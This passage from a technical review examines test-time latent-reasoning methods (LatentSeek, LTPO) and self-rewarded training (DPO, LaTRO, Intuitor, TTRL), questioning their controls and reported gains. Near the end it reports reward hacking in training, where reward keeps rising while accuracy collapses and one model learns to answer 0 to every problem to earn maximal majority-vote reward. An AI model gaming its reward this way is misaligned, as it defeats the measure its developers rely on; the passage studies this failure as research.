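| AIME 2024, JSON | 0.7 | 5.3 | 7.3 |

The paper's introduction reports a gain of 15.23 points over best-of-N on GSM8K, but that result is for answers in JSON format. With boxed answers, the gain is 2.8 points.

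LatentSeek helps most where a model seems to struggle with the answer format. Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 68.1% on GSM8K with boxed answers but 15.3% with JSON, a gap that is very unlikely to come from weaker arithmetic. LatentSeek raises the JSON score to 44.2%, still far below the boxed score. Qwen2.5-14B, which handles both formats, gains less than a percentage point in either. Li and colleagues also added a reward for correct formatting for some models and tasks, so part of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning.

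Two later papers re-ran LatentSeek. One is Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, which introduces LTPO. The other is Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GradCuit*, a successor to LatentSeek from several of the same researchers. All three papers report results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with boxed answers:

| Paper | Ordinary prompting | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 50.2 | 78.5 |
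| Ye and colleagues | 76.9 | 53.2 |
| Yu and colleagues | 81.7 | 82.6 |

The result is a gain of 28 points in the first paper, a loss of 24 in the second and a gain of 1 in the third. Differences this large probably come from the set-up, such as how long an answer may be or how the marking program finds the final number. For example, Li and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, while Yu and colleagues allowed 2,048 for this model.

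Yu and colleagues' comparison is the fairest of the three because every method that needs a self-check uses the same one. Across five models, three benchmarks and both formats, LatentSeek averaged 60.8%, compared with 57.9% for a single attempt with ordinary prompting. Asking the model five times also improved on a single attempt, averaging 60.1% for best-of-5 with self-grading and 62.1% for a majority vote.

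### When to stop matters more than where to move

The reward in LatentSeek could help by steering the vectors or by determining when to stop updating them. The design allows little steering. Li and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step so that its length depends little on the size of the gradient. On the first update, a reward of −0.3 and a reward of −1 therefore move the vectors in the same direction and almost equally far. Later updates can differ more, but LatentSeek averages only 0.86 updates per question on GSM8K and 1.23 on MATH-500.

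Li and colleagues tested the reward by replacing it with a constant −1. On GSM8K with JSON answers, average accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.0%, close to the 61.6% for ordinary prompting. They conclude that the reward's guidance is essential. But a constant −1 also removes the stopping rule, so the method keeps rewriting answers that were already right.

Their test with a perfect reward shows more clearly how much stopping matters. The reward is 0 if the final answer matches the answer key and −1 otherwise. Every update follows a reward of −1, as in the constant version, and the only difference is that the search stops at a correct answer. Averaged over both formats, the perfect-reward version reached 90.2% on GSM8K and 75.5% on MATH-500, compared with 80.2% and 57.8% for self-grading. Li and colleagues describe the search in this setting as close to blind.

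The perfect-reward figures measure coverage (the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct) rather than accuracy. This includes the paper's most striking comparison. With a perfect reward and up to 256 updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 82.8% on MATH-500 and 23.3% (seven of 30 problems) on AIME 2024, compared with 74.6% and 9.3% for GPT-4o. Only Qwen could retry when its answer didn't match the answer key.

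Real graders are much less reliable. The self-reward agreed with the answer key about 83% of the time on GSM8K. Replacing it with a published outcome reward model for maths lowered LatentSeek's score on GSM8K in JSON format from 77.2% to 64.8%. An external reward model is therefore not always better than the model's own judgement, although this result comes from only one reward model on one benchmark.

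To test the effect of random movement, Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the starting vectors once and let the model answer. This did slightly worse than ordinary prompting. The comparison is unfair because LatentSeek gets up to ten more tries, with a check after each. A better control would add fresh noise after every rejected answer and stop when an answer passes the self-check.

Yu and colleagues ran a control like that for GradCuit. Their method adds the sentence "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step" after the question and adjusts its hidden states halfway through the network. Every later token can draw on those states, so the gradient for each state reflects the whole answer rather than a single token. With boxed answers, ordinary prompting averaged 60.5%. Adding the sentence without adjusting it raised the average to 62.0%, moving its states in random directions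 raised it to 64.2%, and the full method raised it to 66.6%. Random movement with a self-check therefore contributed about as much of the gain (2.2 points) as the gradient did (2.4 points).

Even the last 2.4 points may not come from a better direction. Each random step had a total length of 0.001, while Adam initially changes each number in the vectors by about 0.001. With about a dozen vectors of several thousand numbers each, the early gradient steps are roughly 200 times longer. Yu and colleagues say they didn't match the lengths, so larger random steps might have closed some of the gap. They also ran each setting only once.

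### LTPO, step by step

LatentSeek is slow because it writes out a full answer after every update. LTPO avoids this by scoring the vectors before the model has written anything. Ye and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Add $K$ placeholder tokens to the end of the question, between 2 and 10 in their main experiments, and look up their embeddings $H = (h_1, \dots, h_K)$. The prompt tells the model that these tokens contain compressed reasoning, which it may use or ignore.
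2. Add Gaussian noise to get a candidate, $A = H + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$.
3. Run the model once over the question and the candidate. At each placeholder $i$, this gives a probability distribution $P_i$ for the next token.
4. Compute the confidence at each placeholder from its $k$ most likely tokens, and average over the placeholders to get the reward:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top } k} \log P_i(v), \qquad R(A) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} C_i.$$

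5. Move the vectors towards the candidate, by an amount that depends on the reward:

$$H \leftarrow H + \eta\, R(A)\, \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2}.$$

6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, usually 20 times, with $\sigma$ normally shrinking each time. Keep the vectors that earned the highest reward.
7. Place those vectors after the question and let the model write its reasoning and answer as usual.

The optimised vectors supplement written reasoning. Optimising them is also fast. On AIME 2024, LTPO's 20 optimisation steps took Llama-3.1-8B less than 2 seconds per problem, and the whole process took 32 seconds, compared with 63 for ordinary prompting and 870 to 1,000 for LatentSeek.

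### A reward for confidence

If $k = 3$ and the three most likely tokens have probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, their negative logarithms are 1.08, 1.11 and 1.11, and the confidence is the average, 1.10. If the probabilities are instead 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the negative logarithms are 0.02, 4.61 and 4.61, and the confidence is 3.08.

Nearly all of the second score comes from the two unlikely tokens, and the reward rises without limit as their probabilities approach zero. With probabilities of 0.9998, 0.0001 and 0.0001, it is 6.14, twice as high as before, although the first choice already had almost all of the probability.

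The formula can also give a high score to a very uncertain prediction. If 100 tokens have a probability of 0.01 each, the score over the top three is 4.61, higher than the 3.08 for a prediction that gives one token a probability of 0.98. The score is lowest when the probability is split evenly among exactly $k$ tokens, and it rises again when the probability is spread more widely. Ye and colleagues describe a higher score as greater certainty and don't discuss this case.

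Another weakness is that LTPO measures confidence at the placeholders, before the model has written any of its answer. The distribution at a placeholder predicts the next token in the input, which is usually another placeholder. The model could predict that token with high confidence even if it can't solve the problem.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that higher confidence doesn't always mean a correct answer. In one of their examples, the task is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. Vectors with a confidence reward of 4.781 led to the right answer, 2220, while others with a reward of 6.375 led to 120, which is wrong because it contains a 1. They also prove that a small step up in confidence raises the chance of a correct answer only if the gradients of confidence and correctness point less than 90 degrees apart, and that the process can settle on a wrong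 answer with high confidence. These results show how LTPO can fail, but not how often. A mistake in LTPO affects only one question, unlike in methods that train the model's weights on confidence.

### How far do the vectors move?

The quality of the confidence reward matters less if LTPO barely follows it. The reward is always positive for $k$ above 1, so every update moves the vectors towards the latest random candidate, even if it scored worse than earlier ones. A reward of 6 makes the update one and a half times as large as a reward of 4 would. Over enough samples, the updates would average out to the right direction, but LTPO takes one sample per step for about 20 steps, while eight vectors for Llama-3.1-8B contain over 32,000 numbers. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, as GRPO does, would make the updates less noisy.

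Ordinary backpropagation through the frozen model should work and would give a far more accurate direction, although Ye and colleagues say they cannot use it because the reward isn't differentiable. The log-probabilities change smoothly with the input vectors, except where the membership of the top $k$ changes.

The updates are also tiny compared with the noise. Each one moves the vectors by $\eta R/\sigma^2$ times the noise. In the paper's default settings, $\eta$ is 0.005 and $\sigma$ starts at 5. With a reward of about 5, similar to those in the example above, the first update is 0.1% of the size of the noise. If $\sigma$ shrinks by 10% a step, the twentieth update is about 5% of the size of the noise. In the task-specific settings, the first update is never much above 1%.

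LTPO therefore seems to work mostly like best-of-N. It tries about 20 random perturbations of the same placeholders and keeps the one that makes the model most confident. The policy gradient makes small adjustments to the starting point. Ye and colleagues found that keeping the best-scoring vectors worked better than keeping the last ones, which is consistent with best-of-N. The noise is also probably large enough to push the vectors well outside the range of normal embeddings.

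### Counting AIME problems

LTPO had the highest average accuracy over five maths benchmarks for each of the four models Ye and colleagues tested. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 56.79% with LTPO and 54.53% with ordinary prompting. But two of the benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have only 30 problems each. Solving one more AIME problem raises the overall average by two thirds of a point, as much as solving about 44 more GSM8K problems.

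On AIME 2024, Qwen-2.5-7B solved five of 30 problems (16.67%) with LTPO and three (10%) with ordinary prompting. On AIME 2025, it solved four with LTPO and three with ordinary prompting. Those three extra problems account for nearly nine tenths of the rise in its average score. If the two methods were equally good and their results differed on only two problems, LTPO would solve both of those by chance a quarter of the time.

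The table separates the larger benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH-500 and ASDiv-Aug, a set of elementary word problems) from AIME. "Placeholders" means the same prompt and tokens as LTPO, without optimisation. AIME entries give the number of problems solved in the 2024 and 2025 exams.

| Model | Larger sets: ordinary | Placeholders | LTPO | AIME: ordinary | Placeholders | LTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
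| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 2 + 0 | 3 + 1 | 5 + 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.0% | 69.8% | 70.6% | 2 + 0 | 0 + 1 | 4 + 2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.2% | 82.8% | 84.7% | 3 + 3 | 4 + 3 | 5 + 4 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.4% | 3 + 3 | 2 + 0 | 3 + 3 |

Qwen-3-14B showed no AIME gain over ordinary prompting. Across all four models, LTPO solved 28 problems, ordinary prompting 16 and placeholders 14. This combined difference is harder to attribute to luck than any single result, but there are other reasons for caution.

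One concern is tuning. AIME has no training set, so Ye and colleagues looked for settings on GSM8K and then made what they call minimal adjustments. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they used a learning rate of 0.05 on AIME 2024 and 0.0001 on AIME 2025. It's hard to see a reason for a 500-fold difference between two editions of the same contest, other than results on the contests themselves.

The results also depend on the limit on answer length, which was 4,096 tokens. When Ye and colleagues raised it to 64,000 for Qwen-3-14B, the model solved 45 of the 60 AIME problems with ordinary prompting, up from six. So the scores in the main table largely reflected whether the model could finish within the limit. LTPO's answers are less likely to hit the limit because they are shorter, averaging 1,420 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME 2024, compared with 2,886 for ordinary prompting. Ye and colleagues say the optimised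 vectors compress the reasoning. But LTPO's prompt also instructs the model to solve the problem efficiently, with brief calculations at each step, while the ordinary prompt only instructs it to reason step by step. They don't report the length of answers with unoptimised placeholders, which would show how much of the reduction comes from the prompt.

With the longer limit, LTPO solved 25 problems from AIME 2024 and 23 from AIME 2025, while ordinary prompting solved 24 and 21. This is the better test because it lets the model finish its reasoning. The three extra problems out of 60 are mildly encouraging but far too few to establish a gain. The comparison also has no placeholder control.

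### What the controls leave open

The placeholder control shows that much of LTPO's apparent benefit on Llama comes from the prompt. On ASDiv-Aug, Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.6% with ordinary prompting, 89.5% with unoptimised placeholders and 89.7% with LTPO. Over the three larger benchmarks, optimisation added between 0.8 and 1.8 points to the placeholder scores, with settings chosen separately for each model and benchmark.

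Those small gains may depend on the tuning. Ye and colleagues also ran Llama-3.1-8B with one fixed group of settings for every benchmark, and report that LTPO still beat ordinary prompting and LatentSeek. Their table for this test leaves out the placeholder control, but the scores are in their main results:

| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ASDiv-Aug | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
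| Placeholders, no optimisation | 80.7% | 46.2% | 89.5% | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| LTPO, fixed settings | 80.3% | 45.8% | 88.1% | 4 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

With fixed settings, LTPO did slightly worse on all three larger benchmarks than leaving the placeholders unchanged. Its overall average was higher only because of two AIME problems.

The other ablations could also mean that the reward has little effect. Varying $k$ between 5 and 100 changed accuracy on ASDiv-Aug by less than a point for each of three models. Ye and colleagues see this as evidence of robustness, but for both Llama models, unoptimised placeholders scored higher than LTPO did at any of the six values of $k$.

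Outside maths, LTPO's best result was on Date Understanding, a test of working out dates, where it raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 64.4% to 76.4%. The gain was only half a point on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no common-sense questions. Neither test included the placeholder control, so the Date Understanding gain could come from the prompt.

The most useful missing control is random perturbation. Ye and colleagues could have drawn 20 noisy versions of the placeholders, then compared the results of using one at random, using the most confident one, and running LTPO. These comparisons would show whether confidence helps to choose vectors and whether the policy gradient adds anything. Without them, the paper's controls can't establish what the optimisation contributes. No independent group seems to have published a re-run of LTPO, and Yu and colleagues discuss it without testing it.

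### Successors in 2026

Several newer methods apply the same idea to models that read images as well as text. *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (2026) also rewards confidence at the latent positions, because a reward based on the answer would require generating an answer at every step. It reports the same weakness as LTPO, that optimising the reward can replace a correct low-confidence answer with a wrong answer that has high confidence.

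Other methods rely more on additional models. *LatentWeave* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revises hidden states one segment at a time and keeps the main model fixed, but it trains a second model to write short textual hints for each question. *∇-Reasoner* (2026) adjusts the scores for each possible token by gradient descent, using both the language model's own probabilities and an external reward model, which LatentSeek and LTPO avoid. It reports an accuracy improvement of over 20% on a hard maths benchmark.

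Comparisons with repeated sampling are also becoming more careful. *Token-Disentangled Latent Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) gives best-of-N and majority voting 16 attempts, the same as the number of continuations its own method generates, and counts scoring passes and processor time.

*Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) uses likelihood instead of confidence, adjusting a latent vector so that the model assigns higher probability to its own written reasoning. The paper treats likelihood as a stand-in for correctness and suggests replacing it with a "latent verifier" that predicts from the vector alone whether a strategy will work. Such a verifier would be a hidden-state scorer used for steering, and training it would normally require labels.

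## LaTRO and confidence training: rewards from the model's own probabilities

LatentSeek and LTPO use a self-derived reward to adjust the answer to a single question, but the same kind of reward can train the model's weights. Most research on this kind of training uses models that write out their reasoning, so it bears on latent thoughts only indirectly. However, it provides much more evidence about what happens when a model trains on its own confidence.

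### The reward in direct preference optimization

Du and colleagues' claim that latent thoughts "secretly" encode a reward echoes an earlier one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, argued that a language model "is secretly a reward model". They start from the same goal as LTO, a high average reward minus a KL penalty, and from the same solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

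Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so it is impractical to compute. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels when two responses are compared. The remaining term, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is the implicit reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that training has made ten times more likely has an implicit reward of 0.23, and one made ten times less likely has −0.23. The difference of 0.46 corresponds to a 61% chance that a person prefers the first.

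Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the implicit reward into the usual loss for preference pairs and trains the language model on it directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This avoids a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. It worked at least as well as existing methods on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

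However, before training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the implicit reward of every response is zero. The reward the model later learns comes entirely from pairs of responses that people have ranked. Rafailov and colleagues prove that their formula can represent any Bradley-Terry reward, up to a constant for each prompt, but that doesn't mean an untrained model already represents a good one.

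Other researchers compute a score from the logits without any preference data. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) build on a method that picks the best of N answers by self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token distributions are from uniform. They report that self-certainty, unlike other confidence measures, becomes more useful as the number of candidates grows. By contrast, the logit version of SWIFT had to learn its weights from labelled answers.

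### LaTRO: rewarding a rationale for making the answer likely

*Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced LaTRO (Latent Reasoning Optimization), which rewards a model for reasoning that makes a known answer more probable. The written rationale $z$ is "latent" in the statistical sense that it is unobserved for each question $x$ and answer $y$.

Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, which supplies the rationales, and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, which supplies the answer. The probability of the answer is a sum over all possible rationales. Multiplying and dividing by any other distribution over rationales, $q(z \mid x)$, leaves it unchanged:

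$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \sum_z q(z \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_0(z \mid x)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)}{q(z \mid x)}$$

This is the logarithm of an average over $q$. By Jensen's inequality, it is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \parallel \pi_0(z \mid x)\big)$$

Suppose there are only two rationales, equally likely under the original model, and the right answer has probability 0.9 given one and 0.1 given the other. The overall probability of the right answer is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. If $q$ also splits evenly, the bound is −1.20. If $q$ puts 90% on the better rationale, the first term rises to −0.33 and the KL penalty is 0.37, so the bound is −0.69, exactly equal to the log-probability. Raising the bound therefore favours rationales that lead to the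 answer, as long as they remain plausible under the original model.

LaTRO uses the model in training as $q$. The reward for a rationale is

$$r(z) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{\pi_0(z \mid x)}$$

The bound corresponds to $\beta = 1$, but Chen and colleagues used 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.25 on their other dataset. A smaller $\beta$ gives the answer more weight than it has in the bound, so the objective can exceed $\log p(y \mid x)$ and is no longer strictly a lower bound.

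For each question, the model samples $K = 16$ rationales, and the update follows the direction

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[A_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_k \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z_k)\Big]$$

where $A_k$ is the reward of rationale $k$ minus the average reward of the other 15. The first term is REINFORCE with a baseline. The second trains the model to give the known answer after the rationale it wrote.

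In one of the paper's examples, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, so the answer is 3. One rationale correctly adds 2 and 1, and another adds 2 and 2. Suppose the model gives the answer "3" a probability of 0.9 after the first rationale and 0.01 after the second. The log-probabilities are then −0.1 and −4.6. With only these two samples and ignoring the KL term, the advantages are +4.5 and −4.5, so training makes the model more likely to write the first rationale and less likely to write the second.

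The second term applies to every sampled rationale, good or bad, so it also trains the model to answer "3" even after writing that the total is 4. Bad rationales become rarer during training, which limits the problem, but the term could still weaken the link between the reasoning and the answer.

### Gains on GSM8K, with the answers supplied

Chen and colleagues compared LaTRO with the original models and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. The figures are percentages of GSM8K problems solved.

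| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | LaTRO | LaTRO, majority of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 72.9 | 75.8 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 57.2 | 67.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 | 73.2 | 80.1 | 87.0 |

The paper reports average gains of 12.5 percentage points over the original models and 9.6 over supervised fine-tuning. The gain over fine-tuning is notable because the fine-tuned models were trained on human-written solutions, while LaTRO used only final answers. But fine-tuning made Llama worse, so it wasn't always a strong baseline. The researchers also kept whichever version of each trained model did best on the test set, which makes both kinds of training look better compared with the original models.

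On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, LaTRO gained only about 1 point over the original models. It beat fine-tuning by 5.2 points, but fine-tuning had made all three models worse. There were no worked solutions to imitate, so the fine-tuned models had learned to answer without reasoning.

The abstract says LaTRO needs no "external feedback or reward models". It does avoid an external reward model, since the model in training computes the reward. But the claim about external feedback is hard to accept, because the training data includes an answer to every question. One could also check each attempt against those answers and use the result as the reward. The paper doesn't compare the two rewards, so its results can't show whether answer likelihood is better than a simple check.

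Like other methods with a KL penalty, LaTRO can't be applied unchanged to Coconut's deterministic latent thoughts.

### Likelihood rewards after LaTRO

LaTRO's successors from 2025 and 2026 make more use of its main advantage, which is that it needs no verifier. Comparing two explanations with a rule is harder than comparing two numbers, but a model can compute the probability of any reference answer, however long.

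*RLPR* (2025) replaces the model's own answer in a response with the reference answer and averages the probabilities of the reference tokens. The paper considered a geometric mean, which is based on the product of the probabilities, but found it too sensitive to small differences such as synonyms. Suppose a reference answer has five tokens, four with a probability of 0.9 and one with 0.01 because the model would have used another word. The geometric mean is 0.37 and the ordinary average is 0.72. If the lowest probability falls to 0.0001, the geometric mean drops to 0.15 and the average hardly changes.

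*GeneralThinker* (2026) makes the same substitution but uses the log-probability, as LaTRO does:

$$r = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid x, z, a^*_{<t})$$

where $a^*_t$ is token $t$ of the known answer and $a^*_{<t}$ is the part before it. The purpose is to get a graded signal, since a verifier gives two failed attempts the same score even when one came much closer.

Whether the reward uses averages or logarithms seems to matter. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared several versions of the likelihood reward on maths problems and on long answers that no verifier could check, and found that only the log-probability did well in every setting. On problems with checkable answers, it matched or beat a right-or-wrong reward, a comparison the LaTRO paper lacks. This supports using likelihood in place of a verifier, but the method still needs reference answers,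 and a correct answer worded very differently from the reference could earn little credit.

### Rewards that need no answers

A reward based only on confidence or agreement drops the reference answers too. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that nothing outside the model then anchors the score. Let $p_t$ be the model's next-token distribution at position $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, $y_t$ the token it chose, $U$ the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and $H$ entropy. The main rewards are:

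| Reward | Formula | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel p_t)$ | Ruling out most of the vocabulary |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Having one clear favourite at each position |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Choosing likely tokens |
| Probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Choosing likely tokens and stopping early |
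| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common among $N$ attempts, otherwise 0 | Agreeing with the other attempts |

Self-certainty differs from LTPO's confidence score only by a constant if LTPO's average covers the whole vocabulary. It can be higher when the model is split between two tokens than when it strongly favours one. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a self-certainty of 2.08, while 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 and 0.001 give 2.42. Entropy, which is lower for more confident predictions, gives the opposite ranking, with 0.17 for the first distribution and 0.71 for the second.

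Zhao and colleagues built Intuitor by replacing the correctness reward in GRPO with self-certainty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH's 7,500 training problems and compared Intuitor with two versions of GRPO, one that rewarded matching the known answer and one that rewarded matching the majority vote. LiveCodeBench tests code generation, and CRUXEval-O tests whether a model can predict a program's output. All figures are percentages.

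| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Known answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor, whose reward doesn't use correct answers, does almost as well on maths as training with them, and better on code, which neither method trained on. With Qwen2.5-14B, it scored slightly higher than training with correct answers on both maths tests.

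*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that minimising entropy also raises accuracy, across several model families and benchmarks.

Majority voting produced the largest gains. In test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each test question 64 times. The most common answer stands in for the correct one, and 32 of the attempts are scored against it for training. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its GPQA score fell slightly. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose less, from 26.8% to 35.0%. TTRL trains on the test questions, without their answers, so these scores aren't comparable with those of a model that sees the questions for the first time.

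### How much of the gain is formatting?

Some of these models started with low scores for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Before Intuitor training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2% of GSM8K. After training, it solved 71.1%. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* likewise reports its largest gains for maths models that began near zero because they struggled to follow instructions.

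TTRL's results on MATH-500 show a similar pattern. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, the opposite of what we would expect if its mathematical ability were the main limit. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens out of a maximum of 3,072, so many were probably rambling or unfinished. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

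Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated right answers from correctly formatted ones. Before confidence training, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer on 291 MATH-500 problems but put 31 of those answers in the wrong format. After 20 training steps, it reached 289 right answers, all but one correctly formatted. Its score therefore rose by 28 problems while its mathematics got no better. After 40 steps, it was down to 261 right answers. (The paper's text says 235, but its own breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong ones.)

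Formatting can't easily explain every gain. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024 with TTRL. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B random rewards, its performance fell badly, so the gains don't come from just any training.

### Early improvement, then collapse

Longer training usually undoes the gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that during majority-vote training, the reward suddenly jumped while accuracy on held-out tests collapsed. Zhang and colleagues tried self-certainty and both entropy rewards on several base models (models without instruction training). Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Models with instruction training gained little from the start.

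In the broadest comparison, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. Using majority voting as the reward at first matched or beat training on known answers on three benchmarks. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts changed when this decline began but almost never prevented it. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

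The rewards failed in different ways. Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly. The probability reward made answers too short, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. The two entropy rewards led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and raises the average.

Majority voting can fail in a different way, by rewarding a model for giving the same wrong answer every time. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards and learned to give 0 as its final answer to every problem. On a question about preparing a sucrose solution, its reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams, but it put 0 in the answer box. Every attempt did the same, so each got the maximum reward.

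The damage can spread beyond maths. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after their maths training collapsed. Performance on code and general knowledge also fell with self-certainty and entropy rewards, but barely changed with majority voting, probably because that collapse mainly corrupted the model's final answers and left its reasoning intact.

How soon collapse occurs depends on the model and the amount of data. In He and colleagues' tests of majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 remained stable. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 600 training steps, sets of 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, but sets of 512 or more consistently did. He and colleagues also found that models that collapse later tend to gain more from ordinary training on known answers. A short, deliberately unstable run,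 which needs no labels, could therefore help developers choose a model to train.

### Sharpening, and what it leaves unexplained

He and colleagues explain both the early gains and the collapse as sharpening: the training makes the model more likely to produce what it already favours. For majority voting, this follows from the same solution that DPO starts from. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, so fully optimising it multiplies the majority answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $p$ is that answer's probability before the update and $p'$ its probability afterwards,

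$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15, but the model says 12 in 40% of its attempts, 15 in 35% and something else in the remaining 25%. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of 12 grow by a factor of 2.7 in each round:

| Round | 12 (wrong) | 15 (right) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
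| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The reward keeps rising while the model goes from being right about a third of the time to almost never. If 12 had been the right answer, the same training would have greatly improved its accuracy. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that training on majority votes converges on the model's most likely answer, which is reward hacking if that answer is wrong. Real training steps move only part of the way to the full solution, so the change is slower than in the table.

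To test this, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 of 25 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its preferred answer was correct. In the other three, the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Zhang and colleagues also offer an explanation of how greater confidence harms reasoning. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of course, tend to appear where the model is uncertain, so they become rarer as training reduces uncertainty. In Qwen3-1.7B's responses, these connecting words fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps of self-certainty training. At first this prevents needless changes of course, but later it may stop the model from detecting mistakes. The timing fits this explanation, but the experiment doesn't show that the loss of these words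 causes the decline in reasoning.

Sharpening within each problem leaves the majority answer unchanged, so it can't raise the model's accuracy above that of its original majority vote. On AMC, an easier contest than AIME, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy to more than 20 points above its original majority-vote accuracy. Sharpening therefore can't explain the whole gain.

Sharpening alone also couldn't cause a total collapse. The model would keep solving the problems where its majority answer was already correct, so the reward would stay accurate on them. He and colleagues define collapse as the point where less than 1% of the rewards are accurate, so the majority answers must have changed during training, although their theorem assumes that they don't. The model that answered 0 to everything is an example, since 0 can't have been its majority answer on a problem it had just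 solved. Training seems to spread habits from one problem to another, including useful ones like finishing the answer and harmful ones like always giving the same answer.

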